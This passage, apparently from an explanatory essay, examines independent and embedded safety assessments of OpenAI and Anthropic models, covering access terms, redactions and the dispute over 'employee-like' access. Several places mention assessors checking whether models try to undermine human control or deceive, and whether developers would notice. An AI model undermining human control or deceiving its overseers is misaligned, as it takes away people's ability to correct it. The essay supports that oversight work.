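Companies could also have METR remove or anonymize their non-public information. METR promised to mention this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that, apart from cases noted in the report, nothing redacted was important to those conclusions, but it removed some interesting supporting details without saying so in the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and tried to avoid inviting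 comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers influenced these choices.

A customer choosing between two developers would have wanted those comparisons. The pilot worked better for judging the industry as a whole. METR stands by the pilot's conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and the public.

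In October, METR proposed a way to assess the worst plausible behavior of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR saying that independent experimenters should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions. That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools, well beyond the models and information METR describes receiving in the pilot. An assessor with the training code could check what text reaches each grader.

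Access on that scale is useful only if investigators have enough time and reliable tools. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to analyze that it relied heavily on AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. A year later, OpenAI extended outside assessment to training and internal use. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would work with OpenAI's internal systems. The protocols for this work provide for a secure on-site workplace, disclosure of conflicts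 of interest, and cooling-off periods.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
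| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Internal activity of models during training | What OpenAI and Goodfire call "deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's pilot combines limited versions of all three tiers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is studying, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to undermine control, which should bring it close to the graders. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo may consult code and data, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information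 for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request redactions, including of the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a grader misread answers for a month, Apollo might be able to establish this from training records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

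Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. The work was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

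Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will study at least one, but the public report couldn't include the results even if that model did much worse than the released ones. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version, so someone outside OpenAI's management would see them. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce plans a longer assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI says will include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

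METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's October proposal. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug and improve models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

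### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Employees matter, she argued, because they can point out what an assessor has missed. An employee could, for example, tell an assessor that a grader exists, which the assessor has to know before asking for the log of its changes.

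Apollo can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which could discourage an employee from reporting a problem privately. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful. All three researchers have criticized the new terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's public promise.

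Mother Jones argues that an assessment isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the assessors' own announcements support its main facts. Of the assessors, Goodfire seems to have the weakest claim to independence. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles ordinary contract research, as Mowshowitz observes, and its main audience is the company it would be assessing.

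OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the program as part of its commitments under September's White House accord.

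Mowshowitz considers the program's assessors credible and their investigations worthwhile, but he objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls METR's task extremely narrow but thinks the projects are a reasonable first step. That seems fair for agreements that last weeks or months. The terms let Apollo and Transluce explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions, so their reports should show whether they had enough access.

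The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare access at different companies without having to interpret phrases such as "deep access".

### Anthropic's terms and the components nobody has agreed to assess

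Anthropic pledged embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and its October terms, described earlier, give METR broader access. The two had already worked together on an embedded exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated, in which METR tested the company's defenses.

METR still can't see Anthropic's model architecture or customer data. The architecture matters little for judging a reward pipeline. Customer data could matter more if Anthropic used customers' conversations or ratings in training, because an assessor would then have to rely on the company's summary to judge part of the reward.

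METR's work at Anthropic has also had an effect without full public evidence. Its heavily redacted November report on the speed of Anthropic's AI research raised concern in the field, according to NPR, and led some people to call for new regulation. Readers could act on the report's conclusion because they trusted METR.

All of these assessments concern loss of control, deception and similar dangers. None of OpenAI's four assessors has announced plans to measure how often its models write insecure code, to test for dialect prejudice, or to study its annotators' instructions and disagreements. Answering those questions would require less sensitive access than Apollo and METR need for their investigations. GitHub, for example, could run the same prompts with Copilot's filter on and off and publish how often each setting produced insecure code, without hosting an assessor in its offices.
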